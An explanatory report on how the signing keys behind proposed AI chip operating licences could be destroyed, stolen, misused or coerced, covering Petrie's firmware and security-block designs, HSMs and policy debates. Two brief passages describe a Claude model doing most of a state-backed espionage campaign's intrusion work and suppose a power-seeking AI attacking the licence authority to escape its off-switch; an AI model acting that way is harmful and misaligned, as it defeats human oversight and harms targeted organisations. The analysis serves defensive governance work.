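# Protecting the signing keys behind AI chip licences

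## How a chip licence works and what the signing key does

A chip licence is a signed digital message that lets a particular AI chip do a limited amount of work. The chip counts the work it does and, once it reaches the limit, stops or slows down severely until its owner supplies another licence. Researchers have proposed the mechanism for the specialised processors on which companies train and run large AI models, often graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American firm Nvidia. A stolen or smuggled chip would soon become useless without new licences, and a regulator could halt chips in an emergency by no longer issuing them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that these licences are unrelated to export licences, the government permits for shipping goods abroad, because the chip itself reads and enforces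 its operating licence.

The licence authority decides which chips may run. It might be a national regulator, or several governments acting under a treaty. It digitally signs every licence using a secret number called the signing key. Anyone else who obtained the key could also license chips, so protecting it is a separate problem from engineering a chip that stops when it should.

The chips need regular permission to run because the authority could not rely on an "off" command to stop a chip that turned up in the wrong hands. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains that no signal reliably reaches a chip in an unknown location, behind physical shielding and without an internet connection. A smuggler has every motive to keep a chip that way. Petrie's design is therefore a dead man's switch, like the pedal that a train driver must hold down to keep the train moving. The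 chip works only while fresh permission keeps arriving, so the authority can stop it by withholding permission. The drawback is that the chip also stops when permission fails to arrive for any other reason, such as a cut cable or a lost signing key.

### Keys and signatures

Digital signatures depend on a pair of numbers that a computer generates together. The holder keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign. Anyone may have the public key, which can only check signatures. The public key is easy to compute from the private key, but existing computers would take impossibly long to do the reverse, provided the keys are long enough and the method is sound.

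To sign a message, the holder's computer reduces it to a short digest and combines the digest with the private key. This produces the signature, a number of a few dozen bytes, which the computer sends with the message. The recipient's device then runs a calculation on the message, the signature and the public key. The calculation succeeds only if the signer had the matching private key and nobody has altered the message since. If a chip owner changes one digit of a licence, say to allow ten times as much work, the check fails.

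Signing a licence does not encrypt it, but its contents don't need to be secret, so it can be sent by email or on a memory stick. The chip doesn't contain a secret worth extracting either. An attacker who takes it apart and reads out everything in it finds the public key, which cannot be used to make licences. This is a large part of the method's appeal for hardware in the hands of a possible opponent. The alternative is symmetric cryptography, in which both sides hold the same secret. Petrie would add some symmetric circuits as a precaution, because a future quantum computer might derive private keys from public ones, but these circuits would put secrets back on the chip.

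A valid signature shows only that someone used the signing key, not that the authority approved the licence. A chip would accept a licence signed with a stolen key exactly as it accepts a legitimate one.

### The proposals of January 2024

Two American reports set out the idea of licensing AI chips in the same month. One was *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It proposed "operating licenses" for data-centre chips. A hardened security module on each chip would stop the chip from operating unless it had current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence specific to that chip. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically.

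The three argued that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the parts, but lacked resistance to a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware, because commercial security features seldom have to face one. The three estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to add this resistance. They suggested that firmware updates could meanwhile put an early version on chips bound for countries with a high risk of diversion.

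The other report, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, is by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and calls the scheme "offline licensing". As O'Gara and colleagues summarise it, this version has three components. The licence states an amount of work. A meter on the chip records how much work the chip has done, and it could count running time, energy, arithmetic operations or transfers to memory. Throttling cuts the chip's capability when no valid licence is present. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a GPU in the RAND scheme falls back to 1% of its performance when the licence expires, rather than stopping completely.

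Both reports surveyed a range of mechanisms and left the detailed engineering of this one to others.

### A licence in firmware

James Petrie proposed a design the same year in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024). Petrie credits the two reports with the idea and looks for the simplest version that a manufacturer could deliver within a year. The design uses firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads before anything else, so it could in principle be installed on chips that customers already own.

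To keep a rack of chips running, a data-centre operator collects the chips' identity numbers and sends them to the authority through a web portal or even by email. The chips themselves need no outside connection. If the authority approves, it writes a small file for each chip and signs the file with its private key. The file identifies the chip, gives the licence a unique number, and sets how many clock cycles the chip may run. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last a little under six days on a chip running at two billion cycles a second. He suggests that chip makers could distribute the finished files from their existing servers. This would give them no power over who gets a licence, because they cannot sign one.

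At start-up the firmware looks in the chip's memory for a licence and applies four tests:

- The chip number in the licence matches this chip.
- The licence number is higher than that of any licence the chip has used before.
- The amount of work is a sensible figure (a negative number would fail).
- The signature agrees with the authority's public key.

If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and performs no computations. If one passes, the firmware records its number and adds the cycles it grants to the usage allowance, which is how many cycles the chip may still run. The chip then runs normally until the allowance reaches zero, when it halts and the firmware looks for the next licence. An operator who has stored several licences in advance may not notice the changeover. Switching the chip off forfeits the rest of the current allowance, because preserving it would require rewritable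 memory that the owner could not tamper with.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they track running time, which is easy to write into a regulation. A cycle count reveals little about what the chip is computing, but it is arguably enough for a scheme that aims only to switch chips on or off.

The test on licence numbers works only if the chip keeps a record of which licences it has used. An owner who can restore the chip's memory to an earlier state can use the same licence for ever. Petrie proposes recording the numbers in fuses, tiny elements that the chip can burn once and never reset. But a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits, so each licence would have to cover a longer period, and an unlicensed chip would take longer to stop. As a fallback, he proposes that the chip produce a new request containing random data at every start-up,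 for the authority to sign. His later design makes this the normal procedure.

Another weakness of this design is that the public key is part of the firmware file. An owner who could replace it with his own public key could then sign his own licences, and only the chip maker's signature on the firmware prevents this. The chip checks that signature at start-up, a routine feature called "secure boot". A related feature, rollback protection, stops the owner from loading an older release that has a valid signature but no licence check. The firmware design therefore requires protecting both the authority's signing key and the chip maker's firmware signing key. Someone who stole the chip maker's key would not need to forge licences, because he could load firmware that doesn't check for them. Petrie adds that a compromised employee at the manufacturer could do the same without stealing anything.

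According to Nvidia's public documentation, the H100 chip has secure boot and rollback protection. Petrie therefore thought a robust version might take about six months to develop, though he conceded that it would still be vulnerable to physical attacks.

### A licence for every security block

To counter those physical attacks, Petrie's 2025 design would spread thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, across each new AI chip. Each block checks licences independently and controls a minor but essential operation, such as addition or routing data. In his simplest example, the block is a switch that sends a packet of data left or right according to the first digit of the packet's address. When the block's allowance runs out, it stops performing its operation and the chip's results become worthless. Anyone trying to run the chip without permission would have to defeat most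 of the blocks, one by one, without damaging the logic beside them.

The cycle starts when a small noise-driven circuit inside the block generates a nonce, a random 128-bit number that the block will use once. The chip sends the nonce to the authority, normally through the chip's owner. The authority signs a licence valid only for that nonce and sends it back. The block checks the signature and the nonce, and if both are right, it adds a set amount to its allowance. Each operation the block performs then subtracts one from that allowance.

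The nonce prevents reuse of old licences, as the used-licence record does in the firmware version, and the main design needs no permanent memory for it. Each licence is valid only for the nonce it was issued for. Petrie puts the probability that a new nonce matches an earlier licence at about 1 in 10²⁵, assuming 36 trillion earlier licences. His inputs (a thousand blocks on each of a million chips, two licences per block per day, five years) give 3.65 trillion, so the risk is about a tenth of what he states. The estimate assumes that the nonces are random, which Petrie acknowledges is difficult to verify. He sketches a variant block that uses a counter instead.

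The public key sits in mask ROM, memory whose content the manufacturer fixes in the physical pattern of the chip. Petrie prefers this to writing the key into the chip after manufacture, when somebody might write the wrong one by accident or on purpose. Mask ROM also keeps the licence check independent of the firmware signing key, because the blocks treat everything outside themselves as untrusted and no firmware update can change the public key they use to check signatures. The authority cannot change the public key either, which matters a good deal if someone steals the signing key.

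Size is not a major obstacle, because 10,000 blocks would take up around 0.5% of a chip like the H100, which has 80 billion transistors. Each block has roughly 9,000 logic gates, or about 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them used to check signatures. Petrie is more concerned about the years it takes to design new hardware and replace the old, and about the need for chip designers to cooperate. He also expects objections from operators of isolated data centres, who would have to let about 10 kilobytes of random-looking data out of the building each time the chips requested licences.

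Every security block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on, and each restart produces new nonces, so licences stored before a restart don't work after it. If a data centre loses power for even a minute, its chips cannot compute until the authority has answered. Under the firmware design, an operator can store licences and restart without contacting anyone, but a chip owner could also use stored licences to keep computing for a while after the authority had stopped issuing them. Petrie lists such stockpiling among the attacks on his 2024 scheme. The later security-block design therefore gives the authority tighter control, but makes chip owners more dependent on a signing service that works at all hours.

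Both papers discuss that service only briefly. The 2024 paper spends a paragraph on theft of the regulator's key and suggests that several regulators might each have to sign. The 2025 paper lists countermeasures to destruction and theft in a few table entries: backups, tamper-resistant storage, shared control, and different keys for different batches of chips. Neither paper settles who the authority should be, though Petrie argued in 2024 against giving the decision to chip makers because they would have a conflict of interest.

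### Intel On Demand

The closest commercial equivalent of these schemes was Intel On Demand, originally called Software Defined Silicon, which let customers pay to activate dormant functions already built into ordinary server processors. These functions included accelerators for data streaming and in-memory analytics. TechSpot reports that Intel described the method as a licence activation process. The scheme covered fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors but, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*, is absent from the Xeon 6 line that followed.

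Intel now appears to have ended the programme. It archived the public code repository on 10 November 2025, and TechRadar found that it had removed most of the support pages without a formal announcement. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel had largely stopped talking about the programme well before that. TechRadar attributes the failure to customers refusing to pay for silicon they had already bought.

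Intel's precedent shows that a large manufacturer can sell processors with some circuits disabled until the customer has a licence, and can run the licensing as a business. It shows much less about security for AI chips, because Intel's licences covered only optional extras. A customer who bought none still had a working processor, so a missing signature would not have stopped anyone's whole stock of machines. Someone who cheated would have gained the use of a few built-in accelerators, far less than a forbidden supercomputer. The more useful lesson may be the commercial one, that buyers dislike hardware someone else controls, even when little depends on that control.

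### The position in December 2026

As far as is publicly known, no AI chip on sale enforces a signed operating licence. In April 2026 Ansari rated hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", a category for mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. The fast firmware route that Petrie sketched in 2024 is not publicly known to have led to a product either. People who draft international agreements have remained interested. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight detailed proposals for such agreements and found firmware-based offline licensing in three and kill switches in four.

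The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan US bill, responds to the smuggling of advanced chips into China. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would mainly direct the Commerce Department to require location verification and oblige manufacturers to report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The department would also have to study further safeguards, which could conceivably include operating licences, but none of the reported provisions would require a chip to have a licence to run.

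By November the Senate had put the Chip Security Act into its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that all the lawmakers whose consent was needed had agreed to keep the act in the final text. She cited people familiar with the private negotiations, who also said that the act had changed little. It would have the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism on advanced chips that go abroad. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act was likely to become law.

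Nvidia has expanded the use of its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA (2026) presented it in May as a way for operators to see and optimise large collections of GPUs, and installing it was optional at first. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the company then made it a condition of official partner status for cloud providers in the region. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require some specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the tool, so that the Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* puts the coverage at more than 100,000 GPUs, or about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite as the world's stock.

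Fleet Intelligence also uses signatures, but there Nvidia's server checks signed data from the chip, whereas with a licence the chip checks the authority's signature. Each Nvidia data-centre GPU leaves the factory with its own digital certificate, as CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* explains, drawing on The Register. The system uses that hardware credential to sign measurements from the chip, including network delay, and Nvidia's server checks the result. Nvidia also verifies that the chip is running approved firmware, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*. A thief who stole the secret inside one GPU could impersonate only that GPU, perhaps to fake its location, but one who stole a licence authority's signing key could sign licences that every chip with the matching public key would accept.

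The tool only monitors GPUs and cannot disable them, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Jacobs describes this as a deliberate choice to allay fears of a kill switch controlled by the manufacturer. A licensing scheme could reuse much of the tool, including a dependable identity for each chip and a routine for checking firmware. The scheme would still need a meter that the owner cannot reset, logic that halts the chip, and an authority with a signing key.

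## What follows if the key is destroyed or stolen

A licence authority should work out the consequences of each kind of failure before it chooses its defences, because some defences against one failure make another more likely. Each backup Petrie proposes against destruction, for instance, is another copy that could be stolen. The shared control he proposes against theft relies on several parties, any of whom might be unavailable when the chips need licences.

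### After destruction

If the key were destroyed, the authority would notice within seconds, when its next attempt to sign failed. The chips would keep running until their current licences ran out. Suppose there are a million chips, each licence covers one day of continuous work, and renewals are spread evenly round the clock. The average chip would have twelve hours left when the key was destroyed. About 42,000 chips would stop each hour, and none would be running after a day. If every chip renewed at midnight instead, they would all stop at the next midnight.

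Completed rentals of an Nvidia H100 cost $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, a million idle chips lose $66 million a day. The first day's loss is half that because the chips stop gradually, so the total is about $430 million after a week and $1.9 billion after 30 days. At the median advertised price of $3.53, which comes from a different sample, each full day would cost $85 million.

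These estimates are rough. They are too high in one respect, because not every chip is busy all day. But suddenly losing a million chips, about a twentieth of the world's stock of frontier AI chips, would raise the rent on the others. Chips with security blocks would also be newer and more expensive than the H100. Both of these effects would make the true figure higher.

If no copy of the key survives, the owners need new hardware. A server with Nvidia's recent B300 chips sells for $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States (Ferreira 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*). Each server holds eight chips, so a million chips would cost between $63 billion and $75 billion, assuming anyone could make them quickly. This cost and the lost rent measure the same loss, since a chip is worth buying only for the work it will do, so they should not be added together.

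An operator who heard the news in time could make the remaining allowance last longer. In the security-block design the allowance falls with each operation, so a chip that is switched on but idle keeps its allowance. An operator with 10,000 chips and twelve hours left on each has 120,000 chip-hours, enough to run 500 chips at a time for ten days. The operator would probably reserve those hours for the work its customers needed most.

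The plan depends on unbroken power, because a restart resets a chip's allowance to zero and nobody can renew it without the key. A tripped breaker or a technician pulling out the wrong card, which would normally interrupt work for a few minutes, would therefore disable the chip permanently. Petrie also suggests circuits that reset the allowance when they detect tampering with the voltage. Once the key is gone, a false alarm from one of these would also disable the chip permanently.

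His 2024 firmware design would fail less abruptly, because an operator who had stored a month's licences could keep running its chips for a month. The chip maker could also get the chips working again by releasing firmware with a new public key, which is impossible if the key is in mask ROM.

To a chip owner, the destruction of the key initially looks the same as a broken connection to the authority, which Petrie lists as a separate threat. For broken connections, he proposes licences that last for days and emergency routes such as satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices. Longer licences would also give the authority time to fetch a backup key from another site. If there is no backup, the chips will still stop working when those licences expire.

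### After theft

Copying a key leaves the original in place and working. On the day of the theft, the authority can still sign licences and the chips still accept them, so nothing reveals it unless the break-in itself triggers an alarm.

To use the copied key, the thief needs chips and some way to pass their nonces to a computer that holds it. Petrie assumes that each chip has a thousand security blocks, each needing two licences a day. At that rate, 10,000 smuggled chips would require 20 million signatures a day, or about 230 a second, which an ordinary laptop can manage. None of the traffic passes through the authority, so its records show only that 10,000 chips have stopped requesting licences, just as they would if the chips had broken or been scrapped.

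Evidence of the theft would therefore have to come from outside the licensing system. An inspector might find a missing chip running, or a member of the smuggling ring might reveal the theft. This could take years, and the stolen key would also unlock every new chip made in that time with the same public key. The thief could also publish the private key, which is short enough to fit in a single message, and anyone could then license a chip.

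Once the authority learns that the key has been stolen, it can do little about it. Withholding licences stops only the owners who still rely on the authority, because anyone who gets licences from the thief no longer needs it. The authority would presumably go on licensing honest owners much as before. Forged licences work until the affected chips wear out or the authority finds a way to replace the key the chips use to check licences.

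### Four cases, and who gains from them

Licensing can also fail when the key is neither destroyed nor copied. An intruder may get the device that holds the key to sign licences the authority never approved, without extracting the key. Or the people who control the device may refuse to sign, or sign under pressure.

| Case | Effect on the chips | When the authority learns of it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
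| Destruction | All stop as their allowances run out | At the next attempt to sign | With a backup, or never |
| Copying | Any chip that trusts the key can run for the thief | Perhaps never | When the chips wear out or trust a new key |
| Misuse | Some run on licences that nobody approved | When someone compares signatures with approvals | When the intruder loses access |
| Refusal or coercion | Some or all stop, or forbidden chips run | At once | When one side gives way |

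Destroying the key gives nobody any computing power, so it attracts different attackers than other attacks do. A hostile state might want to halt an opponent's data centres, especially if its own chips needed no licence. An extortionist could encrypt the key and its backups and, at $66 million a day, demand a large ransom to restore them. A determined opponent of AI might have no aim beyond destroying the key. A fire, a failed device or a forgotten password does the same damage, so the authority has to plan for destruction even if nobody attacks it.

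A copied key is worth most to smugglers. Ferreira, relaying the Washington Post, reports asking prices of $3 million to $3.4 million in China for B300 servers that cost $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States. Today's servers run without a licence. If future servers needed one, smugglers could charge such prices only by supplying licences too, so they could spend the markup of $2.4 million to $2.9 million per server on getting the key. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. That many chips fill 1,250 servers, on which the markup would total $3 billion to $3.6 billion. Servers may not sell at the asking prices, and 10,000 extra chips would lower those prices, but a billion-dollar attempt to copy the key could still make commercial sense.

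Misuse of the key serves the same customers, but how much they get depends on the design of the licence. The firmware design lets owners store licences, so an intruder with one night's access to the signing device could sign years' worth for a large number of chips. A security block accepts only a licence for a nonce it has just produced. An intruder could still accumulate allowance on chips that were running that night, since Petrie's description gives the counter no upper limit, but the next power failure would erase it. He would have to keep returning to sign more licences, and each visit would give the authority another chance to catch him.

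A refusal to issue licences benefits whoever can put pressure on the key's holders. A government that hosts the authority could cut off foreign data centres during a trade dispute, or staff could stop work over pay. A chip cannot distinguish either case from the authority lawfully withholding a licence, which the mechanism is designed to allow. Whether a particular refusal is an abuse depends on the authority's rules and cannot be determined by cryptography.

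The holder of a key can also be coerced into handing over the key itself. In 2013 American investigators wanted data about one customer of Lavabit, a small encrypted email provider. A court ordered the owner, Ladar Levison, to hand over the private keys that protected the traffic of all his customers. He first supplied them printed in type too small to use. Then, facing a fine of $5,000 a day, he surrendered them and closed the service. The US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld the contempt ruling against him in 2014. A licence authority is exposed in the same way, since a court can order whoever holds its key to hand it over, however secure the vault. The authority could not close in response, as Levison did, without stopping every chip.

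### Who might attack

The main opponent in Petrie's paper is a covert private project with about $1 billion and serious hardware expertise that tries to unlock chips in bulk. A more ambitious opponent is a state that has the chips and openly tries to unlock them. The state may have helped design or manufacture the chips, and may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

Petrie describes both opponents as attacking the chips, but they would behave differently if they attacked the key. With $1 billion to spend on 10,000 chips, the project has $100,000 for each and must succeed thousands of times. If it attacked the key, it could use the whole sum against a few buildings and perhaps a few dozen people, and it would need no hardware expertise. A $50 million bribe would take 5% of the budget.

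A state that wanted to steal the key could use methods that money can't buy, such as placing its own people in the authority or among its suppliers, or compelling anyone within its borders to help. It would also have a reason to hide the theft, since a stolen key is useful only while the authority still trusts it. If several states run the authority jointly, each of them is also a possible thief with a legitimate reason to be near the key.

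Insiders matter to both opponents because they already have knowledge and access that an outsider would have to obtain. An administrator knows where the backups are, and an operator can submit a licence request that looks like all the others. Someone who can erase a signing device may be unable to make it sign, and someone who can make it sign may be unable to copy the key out of it. The authority therefore needs to work out, for each job, which of the four cases its holder could cause alone. An insider can also destroy a key by mistake, as when a tired administrator erases the wrong device.

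AI systems can now do much of an intruder's work. Anthropic described an early case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). A group that Anthropic judged to be backed by the Chinese state used the company's Claude model against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, including collecting passwords and sorting stolen data, while people stepped in for a handful of decisions. The model also made mistakes, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic was reporting on the misuse of its own product and published few details that outsiders could check. Models have improved since, so the case is better read as a lower bound on what they can do now.

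For a licence authority, automated intrusion mainly increases the risk of misuse of the key. No software, however capable, can reach a key in a device with no network connection. But security blocks need fresh licences every day, so some computer must receive outside requests and pass them to the signing device. An automated intruder can continuously probe that computer, the staff's accounts and the suppliers' systems at little cost per attempt. An authority that assumes skilled attackers are scarce will underestimate how many skilled attacks it must withstand.

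The intruder might also be an AI system that the licences are meant to restrain. Petrie gives power-seeking AI as one reason for wanting an off-switch. Such a system would run on the licensed chips, inside a data centre that exchanges messages with the authority every day. This threat is conjectural, but if the scheme is partly meant to stop such a system, the authority has to count it as a possible attacker.

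### The chip maker's key as a second way in

Under the firmware design, the chip maker's firmware signing key is as useful to a smuggler as the authority's own key, so it needs protection at least as good. But the chip maker uses it for every routine software release, and the authority may have no say in how the company stores it.

Rollback protection does not help against a stolen key, because it rejects only old firmware and a thief can give his own firmware a higher version number. The H100's documentation, which Petrie quotes in his 2024 paper, also mentions key revocation, a way for the maker to retire a compromised key. But revocation takes effect on a chip only after an update is installed, and a smuggler will not install it. A thief could also use the key to send honest owners firmware that disables their chips, which would do the same damage as destroying the key.

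The compromised employee whom Petrie worries about could do lasting damage with a single faulty release. A chip will run any signed version that its rollback counter still permits, so an owner who chooses not to update can keep the chip vulnerable indefinitely.

Security blocks stop smugglers from using this route, but honest owners are still at risk. Petrie suggests that a small processor on the chip could carry nonces out and licences in. If that processor runs forged firmware, it can fail to deliver the licences, and the chip stops working.

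Nvidia has had signing keys stolen before. In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into the company's network and took, by the group's account, about a terabyte of data. The files it published included two code-signing certificates with their private keys, which are used to mark Windows software as Nvidia's. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them so that old software would keep working. Within days criminals were using them to sign malware, as BleepingComputer reported in *Malware now using NVIDIA's stolen code signing certificates* (March 2022).

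The group also tried to force Nvidia to remove the limiter that slowed cryptocurrency mining on its consumer graphics cards. Petrie compares his licence check with this limiter and expects the check to be simpler to build.

The stolen keys signed Windows drivers. As far as is publicly known, the key that approves GPU firmware was not among them, so the theft is not evidence of how well Nvidia protects that key. It does show that an expiry date only helps if the device checking the signature enforces it. The security block Petrie describes does not track the date, so it would accept a ten-year-old key as readily as a new one. Microsoft could send Windows users a list of signatures to reject, but there is no equivalent for a chip that checks licences against a permanent public key and receives data only from its owner.

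### Rohlf's test

The security engineer Chris Rohlf (2024), reviewing the CNAS and RAND proposals soon after they appeared, argues that defeating such a mechanism must be extremely expensive, and that ideally the cost should rise in proportion to the number of chips. If every chip has the same software flaw, an attacker who finds it once can use it everywhere. If the attacker must instead extract a different secret from each chip with special equipment, each additional chip costs about as much as the last. Rohlf expects attackers to spend far more on this than anyone spends on breaking into iPhones, and assumes that states will target the source code and the engineers' own computers. He does not discuss the theft of a licence authority's key, but it fails his test of proportional cost even more clearly than a shared software flaw does.

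Suppose it costs *c* to unlock one chip physically and *K* to steal the key. Unlocking *N* chips physically costs *cN*, while unlocking them with the stolen key costs *K* regardless of *N*, so theft is cheaper once *N* exceeds *K/c*. If a chip costs $20,000 to unlock and the key costs $200 million to steal, the two methods cost the same at 10,000 chips. At a million chips, theft costs $200 per chip. These figures are invented, but any others would give the same pattern.

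Key theft is a particular problem for the security-block design. Petrie observes that defenders of computer systems usually have to win every time, while an attacker has to win only once. He claims that his design reverses this because an attacker must defeat thousands of blocks one by one. That is true for someone physically tampering with a chip using a laser and a microscope. But if all the blocks trust one public key, a single theft of the matching private key defeats every block on every chip.

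Petrie's proposals address this in two ways. Requiring several parties to cooperate raises *K*, but the cost still does not grow with the number of chips. Giving each batch of chips its own key makes the cost rise with each additional batch, provided that the authority stores the keys separately so that one theft cannot take them all.

The symmetric blocks that he would add as a precaution against quantum computers would also give some protection if the main signing key were stolen. Each block holds its own 256-bit secret, which the authority also has, so a thief with only the signing key could not satisfy them. The thief would also need the authority's list of secrets, which comes to 32 gigabytes for a million chips with a thousand such blocks each. That fits on a memory stick, so the blocks help only if the list and the signing key are kept in different places by different people.

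Rohlf's condition is also stricter than it needs to be. An attacker is deterred when the total cost is high compared with the potential gain, so a high fixed cost can be enough. An attack that cost one dollar per chip would deter nobody, even though its cost would be proportional to the number of chips. Judging by the smuggling prices above, a fixed cost would have to exceed several billion dollars for 10,000 of the newest chips, and more as the number of licensed chips grows. No published proposal estimates the cost of stealing a well-guarded key, so nobody can yet say whether it would be high enough.

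### Nvidia's objection and the Clipper chip

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, rejects any built-in control that could disable a GPU, calling it "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He says that Nvidia's chips run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, and that good security relies on layers of protection so that no single weakness can shut a system down. He compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. He sees phone features such as remote wiping as different because the owner chooses and controls them.

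Parts of Reber's objection do not apply to the licence proposals. Reber objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge or consent, but an owner who has to fetch licences knows about the mechanism. The signing key also gives its holder no access to the owner's data. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), which was not a reply to Nvidia, says that offline licensing does not imply the power to shut chips down remotely at will. Its authors do not want such a power, and they suggest that several parties, including companies as well as governments, might have to agree before anyone could create a licence.

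How much this reassures an owner depends on the licence terms. If licences last a day and the authority may refuse renewal for any reason, it can shut down a data centre within a day. CNAS's distinction holds only if the authority must renew licences for owners who follow the published rules, or if licences last long enough for an owner to contest a refusal.

Reber has a stronger case on accidents and sabotage, and a licence is in one respect worse than the remote switch he describes, because chips keep running if the switch fails but stop if the licence authority fails. One of Petrie's security goals is that nobody should be able to use the security blocks to prevent legitimate work, yet destroying the key would prevent it on every chip at once. Proponents can answer that Nvidia already asks its customers to trust a central key, since its firmware signing key could be used to sabotage their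 GPUs. That comparison holds for theft but not for loss, because every chip Nvidia has sold would keep working if it lost its firmware key.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in the argument, and its resistance to export enforcement has weakened. In late November 2026 it signalled that it was open to government limits on sales to American adversaries, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. That announcement concerned tracking, and chips keep running if tracking fails, so it does not conflict with Reber's position on kill switches.

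Both sides cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency designed and the US government introduced in 1993. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of it so that investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and decrypt a suspect's calls. Reber presents the chip as proof that central control creates weaknesses for adversaries to exploit, and CNAS calls it a design to avoid.

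Clipper is weaker evidence about stored keys than either suggests. There is no public record of anyone stealing the keys from the two agencies. The best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, was in the chip's procedure and let users encrypt their calls without giving the government access. Clipper failed mainly because hardly anyone wanted to buy it. Its stored keys were also more sensitive than a licence key, since a thief could have used them to listen to private conversations.

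Clipper most closely resembles chip licensing in its attempt to make a central key acceptable by dividing it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology held one half and a division of the Treasury held the other, but both belonged to the executive branch, which wanted to listen in. Critics saw little protection in this split, and foreign buyers had even less reason to trust it. A licence authority that divides its key among departments of one government could expect the same response from chip owners abroad.

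## Creating the key and keeping it in hardware security modules

A licence authority's signing key begins as a random number inside a machine. An ordinary computer would store that number in a file. The CalyxOS team (2026), which develops a privacy-focused version of Android, stopped keeping its signing keys in files because anyone who copies one can make valid signatures indefinitely, and nobody can find out how many copies exist or who has them.

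A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that creates keys, stores them and signs with them without releasing them in readable form. It may be a USB stick, a card inside a server or a box in a rack. *Everybody Be Cool This Is A Robbery* (Campana, 2019) quotes prices of $9,500 to $29,500 for three models, far less than a day without licences would cost. Petrie recommends certified HSMs to protect the signing key from both destruction and theft, though they protect much better against theft.

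### From noise to signature

Petrie's security blocks would check signatures made with the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA). An ECDSA private key is a whole number, typically 256 bits long, that nobody else can guess. An HSM generates this number from unpredictable electrical noise in a circuit. It tests the noise for obvious faults, such as a value that keeps repeating, and then mixes it mathematically to remove bias.

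The quality of the noise matters because anyone can read the public key out of a chip. If a fault left only 32 of the 256 bits unpredictable, there would be 4.3 billion possible private keys, and an attacker could compute the public key for each in less than a day to find the match. Between 2006 and 2008, a mistaken edit in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, limited its software to about 32,000 different keys of each type and length. The fault went unnoticed for well over a year because a weak key looks as random as a strong one.

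The finished key stays inside the tamper boundary, the casing and sensors that separate the module's interior from the outside. If Ladar Levison had kept Lavabit's keys in a module that blocked export, he could not have printed them out for the court, although the court could still have demanded the module.

To get a signature, an outside program sends the module a message or its digest, usually through a standard interface called PKCS#11. The module does the calculation internally and returns only the signature. It must first authenticate the caller with a password, a smartcard or several smartcards from different people. FMD-FOSS's *Setting up a PKCS#11 token* distinguishes the user, who signs, from the security officer, who administers the device. CalyxOS created separate operator, administrator and auditor credentials for its modules.

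If the sensors detect drilling or an opened cover, the module erases its keys. According to Sekhar and Fox's summary of FIPS 140-3, the American standard for such modules, the module must overwrite its secrets with zeros, ones or random data, treat the overwritten values as inaccessible, and signal when it has finished. It must also erase any checksums of the secrets, since a checksum could help an attacker confirm a guess.

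### An alarm that destroys the key

An HSM that detects tampering erases its keys so that a thief cannot take them. Most owners can tolerate this because they can make a new key and tell their customers. A licence authority whose public key is in mask ROM cannot replace its key this way, so any alarm that triggers erasure can make it lose the key. A saboteur can cause this by setting off the sensors, and a failing battery or faulty sensor can cause it without an attacker.

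Passwords carry a similar risk. FMD-FOSS notes that small devices lock after a few wrong attempts. The security officer can unlock a user's password, but on many devices nobody can unlock the officer's own, so the device has to be reset, which erases the keys. A module can also stop signing while its key remains intact. To keep a record of every signature, CalyxOS set its modules to refuse further work once their small internal log is full, so someone has to keep emptying it.

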